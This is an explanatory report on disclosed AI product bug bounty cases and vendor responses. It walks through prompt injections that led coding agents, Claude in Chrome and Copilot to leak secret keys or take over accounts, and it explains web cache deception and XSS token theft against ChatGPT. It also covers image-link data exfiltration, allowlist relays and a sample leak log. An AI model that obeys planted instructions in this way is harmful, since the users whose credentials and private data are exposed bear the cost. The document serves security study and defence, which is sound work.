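# What publicly disclosed AI product bounty reports have revealed

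## How does a flaw in an AI product become public?

A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules. Software companies had run such programs for years before the developers of AI assistants adopted them in 2023. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd host many of the programs, taking in reports and handling payments. Every report starts out private. Flaws that become public usually do so through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder publishes the flaw after the vendor has had time to fix it. Sometimes the vendor issues its own notice, and sometimes nobody publishes anything.

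### The parts of a chat assistant

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. The model takes in text and produces more text. The software logs users in, stores their conversations and, each time a user sends a message, assembles one long text for the model to continue.

That text usually opens with the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, which users normally do not see. The conversation so far comes next, followed by anything the software has retrieved, such as a web page, an uploaded file or an email from a linked mailbox. The text also describes the available tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching the web, running a command or sending a message. The model calls a tool by writing a request in a set format. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text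 and runs the model again. A web page or app then displays the final answer, turning the model's plain output into headings, links and images.

Anyone can put up a web page, send an email or comment on a public software project, and an assistant that reads any of these takes the stranger's words into the same text as the vendor's instructions. The software marks where each part begins and who supplied it, but the model receives those markers as more text. Developers train models to give the vendor's instructions more weight than a web page, but training produces only a tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it. Databases have firmer protection against a similar problem because programmers can send commands and user data through separate channels, so that the database never executes the data, whereas a language model has only one channel. Ignoring every instruction in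 retrieved text would not help either, since users often want the assistant to act on what a document contains.

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its author had no right to instruct the model. It is "indirect" when the text sits in a page, file or email that the model reads. OpenAI (2026) calls the indirect kind "third party prompt injection" and pays for reports of it only if the attack works at least half the time. An ordinary software flaw would rarely need such a threshold, but the same injected text can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

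### Conventional, mixed and model-only findings

The harm a prompt injection can do depends on the system around the model. If the model has no tools and no private data, an injection can do little beyond producing a bad answer. It therefore helps to sort findings by how much of the flaw lies in the model.

A conventional finding is a flaw that would remain if ordinary software replaced the model. For example, Oasis Security found an open redirect on claude.com, which is an address on a trusted site that forwards visitors to a page the attacker chooses. A mixed finding requires both a model that follows planted text and an ordinary weakness around it. Oasis built one from the same redirect. A search result that looked like the real Claude page sent the victim to a chat with a pre-filled prompt. Hidden instructions in that prompt took over the agent, which then uploaded the victim's data to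 the attacker's account. A model-only finding involves only what the model says or does. The standard example is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model gives answers its developer trained it to refuse.

Vendors classify flaws differently, and their labels are a poor guide to how much the model had to do with a flaw. Google counts an issue as AI-related when interaction with a generative model is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. That definition covers both mixed and model-only findings. The reward table in Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists old categories such as code injection alongside two newer ones, "inference manipulation" and "inferential information disclosure". The newer ones earn at most $8,000 and code injection at most $30,000. Microsoft pays a report under the highest category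 it qualifies for, so it could well classify a planted prompt that ends in code execution as code injection.

Most public programs exclude findings that involve only the model. In 2023, OpenAI said it did so because such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed," as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session but accepted prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account. It accepted leaked system prompts only if they contained sensitive information. Microsoft does not normally pay for leaked system prompts.

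Press accounts of Google's current AI program can mislead readers about whether it covers prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* both list prompt injection as out of scope, but Google has since paid for an injection. The SecurityWeek article also lists attacks that modify a victim's account or leak a victim's data as in scope, and injection is an obvious way to carry them out. The exclusion makes sense only if it covers injections that produce nothing worse than objectionable content.

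### One report, three vendors

That payment came out of an attack called "Comment and Control", which is a useful example because its finder reported it to three vendors and later published their replies. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, describes how AI agents that work on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and review code, could leak the secret keys of the projects they served. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, first found the flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, an agent that checks proposed changes to a program. The agent's software pasted the title of each proposed change into the prompt, so an attacker could open a change whose title contained instructions. The agent had a command line and ran in the same environment as the project's keys, so it could look the keys up and post them in its public review. With two researchers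 from Johns Hopkins University, Guan got similar results from Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The finding is mixed because the model followed instructions in a stranger's text, and the software had given it tools and secrets it did not need for the job.

The first step is to submit a report that meets the vendor's requirements. In the rules it posted in May 2026, Anthropic asks for a working proof of concept with steps its staff can reproduce, and normally for one flaw per report. Microsoft wants the conversation ID so its engineers can find the exchange. According to the timeline in BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, Guan's report went to Anthropic through HackerOne on 17 October 2025 and to Google on 29 October. GitHub received its report on 8 February 2026.

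The vendor's or platform's staff then triage the submission, checking whether the flaw is real, new and within the rules. A submission that passes is a valid report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days. It pays only for the first of several duplicates, and pays one bounty for all flaws that share an underlying cause. Triage can also go wrong, as when GitHub closed Guan's report as "Informative", a status for reports that call for no fix, saying that the issue was known and that its staff could not reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to keep these keys from the agent, so the leak could hardly be intended behavior. GitHub reopened the report and paid.

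Staff also rate the severity of a valid report. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10; Microsoft has its own grades, from low to critical. Anthropic scored Guan's finding at 9.3 and then raised it to 9.4, which is critical, and paid $100. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported that Google paid $1,337 and GitHub $500. Anthropic's 2026 rules may explain its small payment. They set a discretionary bounty of $100 for reports that lead the company to describe a risk in its documentation. They also place flaws in GitHub Actions, the service on which these agents ran, outside the core products unless the flaws also affect a core product. Anthropic revised its documentation after the report and told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The rules date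 from more than five months after the payment, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

The quality of a report can affect the bounty as much as the severity of the flaw does. Microsoft pays $10,000 for a poor report of a critical code-injection flaw and $30,000 for a thorough one.

Companies do not always repair a flaw after paying for the report, and the fixes in this case were narrow. Anthropic blocked the one command that Guan had used to read the keys, although other commands can read the same data. Guan argues instead for giving an agent only the tools on a short approved list. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google added warnings to the system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. Accounts of GitHub's response differ. BestHub records a fix on 4 March 2026, but in the reply that Guan quotes, GitHub calls the problem an architectural limitation and says only that it is exploring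 further restrictions.

Guan published on 15 April 2026, six months after the first submission. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE (a public identifier for a known vulnerability) or published an advisory. Guan told Lyons that some users were still running a vulnerable version.

Whether finders may publish a flaw depends on the program. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* that OpenAI's first rules kept details confidential until its security team authorized their release. Anthropic has loosened its terms. The first version of its disclosure policy on HackerOne, from August 2024, barred finders from discussing even resolved flaws without express consent (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic now affirms their right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing, but they must still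 wait for its written confirmation.

### Where findings surface

The public record comes in several forms, which are good evidence for different things. Platform pages give details of payments but almost none of the flaws themselves. A day after OpenAI's program opened, Pringle found on its Bugcrowd page that 14 flaws had earned rewards averaging $1,287.50. Most of the rewards were between $200 and $300, and one was $6,500, but the page did not describe the flaws. HackerOne can also publish a whole report, including the correspondence and sometimes the amount paid, if the vendor agrees. Such a report is the best single piece of evidence because it includes the vendor's own acknowledgment of the flaw.

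An advisory or a CVE normally means that the vendor has accepted a flaw as real, but it doesn't show whether a bounty was paid. For example, CVE-2025-53773 covers a flaw in GitHub Copilot through which an injected prompt could get it to edit a configuration file and so run an attacker's code. The lack of a CVE proves very little, because many flaws in cloud services never receive one. Vendors fix these flaws on their own servers, so customers have nothing to update.

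Most of what outsiders know about how these flaws work comes from researchers' own write-ups. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* collects several from August 2025, in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger described attacks on a different coding agent or assistant day after day. A write-up shows that an attack worked at least once, on one version. On whether the report was valid and whether the vendor paid, it is only as reliable as the correspondence it includes. Guan gives report numbers and quotes the vendors, while Oasis states that it reported its findings to Anthropic before publication, which establishes that Anthropic received them but not whether it paid. Conference talks deserve about the same trust, because organizers choose them for interest and a demonstration on stage doesn't prove that the vendor agreed.

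Unlike write-ups, which describe individual flaws, annual reviews report total payments. In its 2024 review, available on its *Bug Bounty* blog, Microsoft reported $16.6 million in awards to 343 researchers across all its products. This is firm evidence that the company paid researchers, but readers cannot link any of the money to a particular flaw in an AI assistant.

### The programs since 2023

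OpenAI (2023) opened its bug bounty program on Bugcrowd on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. Microsoft followed on 12 October, offering up to $15,000 for flaws in the AI features of its Bing search engine. It has since renamed the program after Copilot and doubled the maximum. On 26 October, Google announced in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) that it was extending its Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), its name for its bug bounty programs, to attacks specific to generative AI.

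Google at first handled some AI reports under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. These distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature and needs safeguards around it. Prompt injection does not fit neatly into either category. On 6 October 2025, Google moved these reports into a dedicated AI VRP with a single set of reward tables. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) presented the change in *How we're securing the AI frontier* as a way to clarify what was in scope. OpenAI instead added a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, on 25 March 2026. It takes reports of abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, including hijacked agents, and staff can pass reports between the two programs.

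OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty to $100,000 in March 2025, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company added bonuses in November 2026 that can bring the total to $172,000.

Anthropic began by paying for the model-only findings that the others had left out. By August 2024 it was already running an invitation-only model safety bounty with HackerOne, and in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of topics. Ordinary security flaws went to a separate disclosure program without bounties, which Anthropic closed to new reports on 7 May 2026, sending finders to its paid, public bug bounty instead. Guan's $100 dates from November 2025, so Anthropic was already paying for some security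 reports before the change.

Jailbreak bounties have grown too, mostly out of public view. Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, whose participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even resolved jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) runs a private program that pays up to $50,000 for jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, split its own bounty program into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google had the same problem with its program for open-source software and paused submissions of product vulnerabilities there in October (Arntz, 2026, *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*). Anthropic still accepts AI-written reports, but the finder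 must validate the flaw first, and the company may close a false or purely theoretical report as "Not Applicable".

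## How did researchers take over ChatGPT accounts?

In March 2023, a few weeks before OpenAI opened its bounty program, two researchers showed that an attacker could take over a ChatGPT account by getting its owner to click one link. They exploited the way the website stored copies of its responses, a type of weakness known since 2017, and didn't need to trick the language model.

An attacker can take over an account without its password by copying its session token, a long string that the site gives the browser after login. The browser sends the token with each later request so that the user need not log in again. The server accepts the token from whoever sends it, so a code sent to the owner's phone at login gives no protection once someone has copied the token. In 2026, criminals used malware on users' computers to copy the browser cookies that held Claude session tokens, then ran up usage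 on the victims' accounts, according to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*. Anthropic ended the sessions, deleted saved payment cards and refunded the charges. That theft involved no flaw in Claude, but in the ChatGPT cases the website itself exposed the token.

### How web cache deception works

A web cache is a server that stores copies of a website's files and sends them to visitors, so the site's own server (the origin server) doesn't have to produce them again each time. Large sites usually rent caches from content delivery networks (CDNs) such as Cloudflare and Akamai. Caching suits files that are the same for everyone, such as logos and style sheets, but not private pages, because a cache doesn't check who is requesting them.

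*Web cache deception*, a guide from the security-testing software maker PortSwigger, explains that a cache first looks for a stored copy that matches the request, usually by comparing web addresses. If there is none, it passes the request to the origin server, then applies its rules to determine whether to store the response. Many of these rules depend only on the address. One common rule stores anything whose address ends in a typical file extension, such as .css for style sheets, and another stores everything in a certain folder. Such rules are safe only while the cache and the origin server interpret each address the same way.

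Web cache deception exploits a disagreement between them. Omer Gil introduced the attack in 2017 with a demonstration on PayPal, as Mirheidari, Crispo and colleagues (2019), in *Cached and Confused*, recount. It goes like this:

1. The attacker takes the address of a page that shows private data, adds the name of a style sheet that does not exist, and sends the link to a victim who is logged in.
2. The victim opens the link. The browser sends the victim's session token along with the request, and the cache, which has no copy, passes everything on.
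3. The origin server ignores the made-up file name, as many servers do by default, and returns the victim's private data.
4. The cache applies its rule for addresses ending in .css and stores the response as if it were a style sheet.
5. The attacker requests the same address and receives the stored copy.

The attacker does not need an account on the site. In the first of two surveys, Mirheidari and colleagues found 16 vulnerable sites among 295 popular ones and could exploit all 16 without logging in.

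The attacker has to reach the cache the victim used, because a CDN's caches in different cities may hold different copies. When the researchers placed the victim in Boston and the attacker in Italy, the attack failed on 19 of 25 vulnerable sites, although an attacker can often get around this by contacting the right cache server directly. The attacker also has to act before the copy expires. Of 19 sites tested for this, 16 still returned the data after an hour and nine after a day.

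### ChatGPT's session endpoint

Gal Nagli, the founder of the security company Shockwave, found the flaw while studying how ChatGPT logs users in. *OpenAI quickly fixed account takeover bugs in ChatGPT* (Paganini, 2023) reproduces the posts in which Nagli described it on 24 March 2023. At each login, the browser fetched the user's name, email address, picture and access token from a single address, the session endpoint. The token was a JSON Web Token, a signed string that serves as proof of login. When Nagli added a made-up .css file name to the endpoint's address, the server still returned the session data, and the cache stored it. Anyone who then requested the same address could collect the token and use the account.

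Nagli emailed OpenAI at 19:54, got a reply eight minutes later, and recorded a fix on the live site at 21:31. OpenAI had used a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, to stop the caching server from caching the session endpoint.

The fix lasted a few hours at most. Several people found ways around it, including the security researcher Ayoub Fathi, and Nagli wrote that this was unsurprising. Fathi first targeted a different endpoint, which supplies a user's list of conversations. He put encoded line breaks, each written as a percent sign followed by a code, between the real address and the made-up file name. Some servers decode the line break and ignore everything after it, which in this case left only the address of the conversation list. A cache that doesn't decode it treats the whole string as an address ending in .css. The stored response gave the attacker the titles of the victim's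 conversations.

Fathi then bypassed the fix on the session endpoint too. According to Arghire's *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT*, the bypass worked on all of ChatGPT's endpoints, so an attacker could read full chats and account status as well as titles. Fathi helped OpenAI with a complete fix and published the findings on 25 March, after the company confirmed that the fix worked.

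The first fix failed because it made an exception for one address but left the cache and the server interpreting addresses differently. The cache still stored responses because their addresses ended in .css, while the server ignored the extra text. The exception did not cover the conversation list, and it evidently missed some ways of writing the session endpoint's address.

OpenAI could have foreseen this, because Mirheidari and colleagues had tested the encoded line break in 2019, along with three other encoded characters, in a second survey of 340 sites. They found 25 vulnerable sites, 11 of which resisted Gil's original technique and were vulnerable only to one of the variations. They concluded that defending a site by adjusting its configuration was "difficult and error prone".

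OpenAI fixed the flaws that Nagli and Fathi reported but paid neither of them a bounty. Arghire and Paganini both say this was because OpenAI had no bounty program at the time. The dates support this, since OpenAI announced its program 18 days after Nagli's report.

### The "wildcard" variant

In February 2024, a researcher publishing as Harel Security Research described another account takeover, in which the same endpoint leaked. OpenAI was paying bounties by then, and the reported bounty for this report was $6,500, about five times the early average that Pringle reported.

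In *ChatGPT Account Takeover*, a podcast episode about the write-up, Sublimetechie traces this attack to a broad caching rule for the /share/ path, which is for conversations that users have chosen to share by link. Caching those pages was reasonable, but the rule used a wildcard that covered every address beginning with /share/, so the attack didn't need a made-up style sheet.

In a web address, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a path that enters the share folder, goes up again and then names the session endpoint leads to the session endpoint. Browsers normally simplify such a path before sending it, so the attacker has to replace a slash with its percent code to prevent this. OpenAI's server decoded the path and returned the session data of whoever had clicked the link. Cloudflare's cache stored this response because the undecoded path matched its rule for addresses beginning with /share/.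 The attacker then fetched the copy and took the token from it, as in Nagli's attack.

OpenAI's setup was not unusual, and switching to another CDN would not by itself have solved the problem. PortSwigger (2024) found that the CDNs Cloudflare, Google Cloud and Fastly applied their caching rules before simplifying paths. If a site combined one of them with popular server software that did simplify paths, such as Nginx or Microsoft IIS, an attacker could exploit every caching rule that covered a folder. Amazon CloudFront, Microsoft Azure and Imperva simplified paths first, but this allowed a different attack when the origin server stopped reading the path at a character that the cache treated as ordinary text.

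### Which fixes remove the whole class?

A lasting fix has to work however an attacker writes the address. PortSwigger recommends that servers add a header, an instruction sent with the data, to every response they generate for a particular user. The header marks the response as private and forbids caches to store it. Because the server attaches it to the response, it protects every endpoint regardless of the address used.

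The header works only if the cache follows it, and many site owners set their caches to ignore it. Mirheidari and colleagues found that caches had stored pages whose headers prohibited it. In their 2019 tests of four CDNs' default settings, Akamai stored files with certain extensions regardless of the header, and Fastly honored only the "private" instruction. The second half of the fix is therefore to make sure no caching rule can override the header. If a CDN does not allow this, PortSwigger suggests turning the rules off or using a server that reads addresses the same way the cache does.

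Narrower defenses would have stopped some of the ChatGPT attacks. *Web Cache Deception Attack revisited*, by Cloudflare's Ka-Hing Cheung, suggests that servers could also reject addresses with extra text at the end. This would have blocked Nagli's link, but probably not the wildcard one, which the server decoded into an ordinary request for the session endpoint. Cheung also describes Cache Deception Armor, an optional Cloudflare feature that checks whether the type of data in a response matches the file extension in its address. The feature should have refused to store session data under a .css name, because that extension is for style sheets. The wildcard link needed no file extension, so the feature would have had nothing to check.

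### Running a script inside ChatGPT

An attacker can also steal a token without any caching, through cross-site scripting (XSS). In this attack, a script that the attacker gets to run inside a site's own pages can act as the logged-in user and read much of what the site makes available to that user's browser. Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot* describes two XSS flaws in ChatGPT, each dangerous only in combination with other weaknesses.

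When ChatGPT quotes from an uploaded file, it shows a citation icon that opens the file. Imperva's researcher uploaded a web page containing a script and clicked the icon, and ChatGPT opened the page as part of its own site. A browser safeguard called a Content Security Policy blocked the script. The policy allows a script to run if it carries a nonce, a code that the server should change with every request. ChatGPT's nonce stayed the same, even for another account at a different IP address, so the researcher copied it into the file.

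At this point the researcher could attack only their own account. Sharing the conversation did not help, because ChatGPT let only the uploader open an uploaded file. However, any user who knew the right identifiers could download the files attached to public GPTs, the customized versions of ChatGPT that users can publish. The researcher still needed a shared conversation that cited one of those files. The server accepted messages that a user had labeled as coming from the assistant, along with any citation details the user supplied. (Security researchers call it mass assignment when a server copies a user's input into fields that the user should not control.) The researcher forged an answer whose citations pointed to the malicious file and shared the conversation. Any user who opened it and clicked a citation ran the script. OpenAI changed the code so that a citation opened the file's download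 address directly instead of building a page from the file's contents.

The other flaw was in how ChatGPT turned citation details into links to websites. It didn't check what kind of link they contained, so a forged citation could hold a script in place of a web address. Because of how ChatGPT opened these links, the script ran only if the user held down a key while clicking. But ChatGPT allowed other sites to embed its pages, so the researcher put a shared conversation in an invisible frame over a page that asked visitors to hold the key and click. The victim was logged out inside the frame, because browsers withhold a site's cookies when it is embedded in another site. The script got around this by sending the whole window to a page it had created under ChatGPT's own address, where the victim's login applied again. From there it could take over the account.

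OpenAI fixed the link flaw within hours by allowing only web, email and telephone links, so the chain counts as fixed. Imperva thanks OpenAI for its cooperation but doesn't mention a bounty, so whether OpenAI paid one is unknown. The researcher wrote the assistant's message by hand, so the attack didn't depend on the model's behavior.

### Paid and unpaid cases since 2025

Cross-site scripting became more valuable to attackers when AI companies started making browsers. The security company Hacktron found that two of these browsers had nearly the same design, which gave web pages on the vendor's own domains special powers so that the assistant could open tabs and read pages for the user. A cross-site scripting flaw on any of those pages, even a neglected page, gave an attacker the same powers. Both vendors paid Hacktron bounties.

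Hacktron's *Securing Perplexity’s AI Browser from a One-Click UXSS* (2025) describes an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser through a vulnerable logout page on a fellowship site. A script planted on that page could use the browser's assistant to open Gmail, read the victim's mail and change the victim's Perplexity username. Hacktron reported the flaw on 19 August 2025. Perplexity released a patch within 24 hours and paid $6,000.

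The equivalent flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas was on the company's forum, which accepted messages from other browser windows and opened any link they contained. *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, by Hacktron researchers Pedhapati and sudi, explains how a script running there could list the addresses of all open tabs many times a second. The script could steal access to other services this way because OAuth passes a login code through the address bar. The researchers demonstrated the theft on a GitHub account linked to ChatGPT, but did not take over a ChatGPT account. OpenAI paid $5,000 and fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-11326, in version 1.2025.288.15. According to Rapid7, the new version limits the special powers to pages under chatgpt.com. A script flaw on one of those pages could presumably still reach them.

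In some chat services, the script has come from the model's answers. Genspark's AI Chat displayed answers without removing web code from them, so if a prompt got the model to write such code, the code could run in the user's browser. The finder, who publishes as vuvannam12082005, used Gemini 3 Pro and noted that other models, such as Claude, were less likely to comply, so the attack depended on the model as well as the display flaw. Genspark fixed the flaw, which the finder rated critical, and gave the finder a month of its premium subscription.

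An attacker can also plant the text in advance and wait for the victim to ask about it. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports that a bank's chatbot would run a script hidden in the reference line of a bank transfer. A customer who asked for the month's transactions could lose control of their banking session. The bank fixed the flaw quickly, but it is not known whether it paid a bounty.

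Zenity's *Claude in Chrome* describes the most direct attack on an AI account in this period, which earned no bounty. It targeted the extension that lets Claude operate a user's browser. The victim asked Claude to summarize recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and ran harmless-looking code that loaded the attackers' script. Claude's website lets users log in through an emailed link, so the script requested a link for the victim's account, read it in the inbox and used it to log the attackers in. This gave them access to the victim's past chats, uploaded files and connected services. The researchers took over Slack and X accounts in much the same way.

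Zenity reported the underlying injection to Anthropic on 27 December 2025 and the account takeover on 12 January 2026. HackerOne closed the second report a day later as a duplicate of the first. On 27 January the first report was closed as "Informative", and Anthropic ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure program, which paid no bounties. The weaknesses were still present when Zenity published its findings.

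## How can an image in a chatbot's answer leak private data?

If a chat page displays images from any website, a single image in the assistant's answer can send private text from the conversation to an attacker's server. The attacker doesn't need to take over the account or run a script in the page. Researchers found this form of data exfiltration in Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude and Bard in 2023, and in 2026 they were still finding new versions of it in Microsoft's Copilot.

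### From planted text to a server log

Language models usually format their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses plain characters for headings, links and images. An image is written as an exclamation mark, a description and a web address. The chat page converts this into HTML, the code of web pages, and the browser loads the image without a click by sending a request with the full address to the server that holds it. Marketing companies have long placed invisible images in emails and used these requests to detect when someone opens a message.

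In a chat, the model writes the address, so planted text can get it to put private data there. Suppose a user tells an assistant about a dentist appointment and later asks it to summarize a web page about baking bread:

1. The page contains a hidden sentence telling the model to end its summary with an image from a certain server and to add the user's appointment to the image's address.
2. The assistant's software retrieves the page and puts its text, including the hidden sentence, into the prompt.
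3. The model writes the summary and the image link.
4. The chat page displays the answer, and the browser requests the image.
5. The server records the request and returns a transparent image one pixel wide, so the user sees only the summary.

The server's log would then contain a line like this (slightly simplified):

```
203.0.113.7   16 Nov 2026 10:42:07   GET /dot.png?note=dentist+Tuesday+3pm   200   Firefox
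```

The log line contains the user's IP address, the time, the requested file, a code showing that the request succeeded and the name of the browser. Websites normally use the part of the address after the question mark for options, such as the size of a picture. Even if the server ignores that part, the log still stores the appointment written there.

Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, documents most of the early cases. Its *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* includes a real log line from September 2023 in which the leaked text is a link to a video on the service HeyGen.

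Image leaks are mixed findings because they involve both the model and the page that displays its answer. The model has to follow the planted text, and the page then has to load an image from an address that an attacker chose.

### Vendor responses in 2023 and 2024

Roman Samoilenko found the leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and Rehberger found it independently a few days later, according to Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins*. In Samoilenko's attack, a web page added instructions to any text a visitor copied, so visitors pasted those instructions into ChatGPT themselves (Willison, 2023, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*).

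Bing Chat made the attack easier because it could read the page the user had open. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* shows that a comment or an advertisement on a page was enough to steal other data from the same page. In the demonstration, the planted text took over the assistant immediately, but the image appeared only two turns later. The image's address held a short summary of the page and the chat, along with any passwords on the page.

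Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and to OpenAI the next day. Microsoft fixed it in about ten weeks. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps* records OpenAI's decision as "won't fix". Over the next 16 months, Rehberger reported similar leaks in at least seven more products. In the table, "unknown" means Rehberger's account mentions no bounty.

| Product | Reported | Response | Bounty |
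|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 8 April 2023 | Fixed by 15 June 2023 with a list of allowed image domains | Unknown |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 9 April 2023 | "Won't fix"; partial fix in December 2023 | Report declined |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 12 July 2023 | Closed 26 July 2023; images load only after a click | Unknown |
| Azure AI Playground (Microsoft) | 24 July 2023 | Fixed 13 September 2023 by breaking the image notation | Unknown |
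| Vertex AI Generative AI Studio (Google) | 30 August 2023 | Accepted in 22 minutes; fix confirmed 19 October 2023 | Paid 16 September 2023, amount unknown |
| Bard (Google) | 19 September 2023 | Fix confirmed 19 October 2023 | Unknown |
| Colab AI (Google) | 29 November 2023 | Fixed; report closed in January 2024 | None |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | Valid but already known, 6 March 2024; later fixed with a limit on image domains | Unknown |
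| AI Studio (Google) | By August 2024 | Fixed within 24 hours of a public post | Unknown |

Some of the gaps in the last column are due to timing. Microsoft fixed both of its flaws before it opened its AI bounty program in October 2023, and OpenAI received Rehberger's report two days before its own program began.

Google's decisions to pay for one leak but not the other are harder to reconcile. In both Vertex AI and Colab, victims had to paste the malicious text into the chat themselves, because neither assistant could yet fetch outside content. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* reports that Google rated the Vertex AI leak as high in impact but low in likelihood, and paid for it. Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024) reports that Google fixed the Colab leak without paying. Rehberger also thought the Colab leak was minor, but warned Google that it would become serious once Colab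 gave the model the contents of users' notebooks. Google added that feature in 2024, after fixing the leak. A bounty based only on what the assistant could read when the leak was reported would have undervalued the report.

OpenAI's refusal left ChatGPT open to the attack for more than eight months, while the company added browsing and custom GPTs. Rehberger sent it a draft article on more advanced versions of the attack on 23 September 2023 and received only an automated reply. According to SecurityWeek, on 12 December he published an account of a custom GPT called "The Thief", which asked users for their email address and password and sent both to an outside server. OpenAI began to restrict images later that month.

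### What each defense does

The surest defense is not to load images from other websites at all. Google did this in Vertex AI by no longer turning links and images into HTML. Rehberger thought this was probably the best fix for security, especially in a product where images had little use.

In the attack on Claude, the planted text was in the middle of an uploaded biography of Albert Einstein. Anthropic's fix kept images but required the user to click "Show Image" before anything loaded, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. This stops the automatic leak, but a user who clicks out of curiosity can still complete the attack.

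Some fixes covered only one way of writing an image. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* reports that Microsoft inserted a space into the Markdown notation so that the page no longer recognized the image. Such a fix can miss other notations, as a later attack on Google's AI Studio shows. In Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio*, Rehberger had mixed success with Markdown, but asking the model for an HTML image tag worked. One employee's malicious performance review, uploaded with a batch of others, could send out summaries of all of them, one image per file. Google responded by displaying such tags as text.

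Telling the model not to produce images is an even weaker defense. Colab's system prompt contained this instruction, but Rehberger got around it by asking the model to join fragments of text into an image link.

A Content Security Policy, the safeguard that blocked Imperva's script in ChatGPT, can also list the domains from which a page may load images. The browser enforces the list however the model writes the image, so the protection depends on which domains are listed. Microsoft used this approach for Bing Chat and allowed four of its own domains. Willison notes in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that GitHub's 2024 fix for Copilot Chat also blocked images from untrusted domains.

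OpenAI instead had the ChatGPT web app send each image's address to an OpenAI server, which classified it as safe or unsafe before the app displayed the image. OpenAI did not publish its criteria. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger tested the check with 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them passed. He then leaked the word "hi" as two separate images, though this method was slow and easy to notice. Because the check ran in the web app itself, OpenAI had to add it separately to each of its other apps, and the iPhone app did not yet have it. Rehberger welcomed the change as a step in the right direction, while Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called it "half-baked" and asked why OpenAI had not just blocked outside images.

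### How allowed domains became relays

A list of allowed domains protects data only if an attacker cannot receive it at any of them. Within months of the first fixes, Rehberger showed that Bard's list did not meet this condition. Google's policy blocked images from unknown servers but allowed every address under google.com, where anyone can run a small program written in Google Apps Script. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes one that copied whatever followed the question mark in its address into a Google Doc. The browser allowed the request because it went to Google, and the attacker read the victim's conversation in the document.

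The attacker's instructions reached Bard in another Google Doc, and Rehberger needed ten attempts to get their wording right. Google's fix left both the images and the list in place, so Rehberger suspected that Google had started filtering data out of the addresses.

Other companies made similar mistakes. The list of allowed domains for Salesforce's Agentforce, an assistant for sales and service staff, included one whose registration had expired. Willison recounts in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and received customers' email addresses there. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agents from producing links to untrusted addresses. In January 2026, Willison described a leak in the email assistant Superhuman, which allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on that domain and saves data included in a web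 address, so an attacker's form could collect the contents of dozens of emails. Superhuman fixed the flaw. It is unknown whether either company paid a bounty.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs used the same weakness in EchoLeak, their attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's mail, files and chats. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed its patch in May. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3.

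Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. Images in earlier attacks, dating back to 2023, had also loaded without a click, but the victim had usually directed the assistant to the attacker's page or file. In EchoLeak, the attacker sent an email, and the victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question about work.

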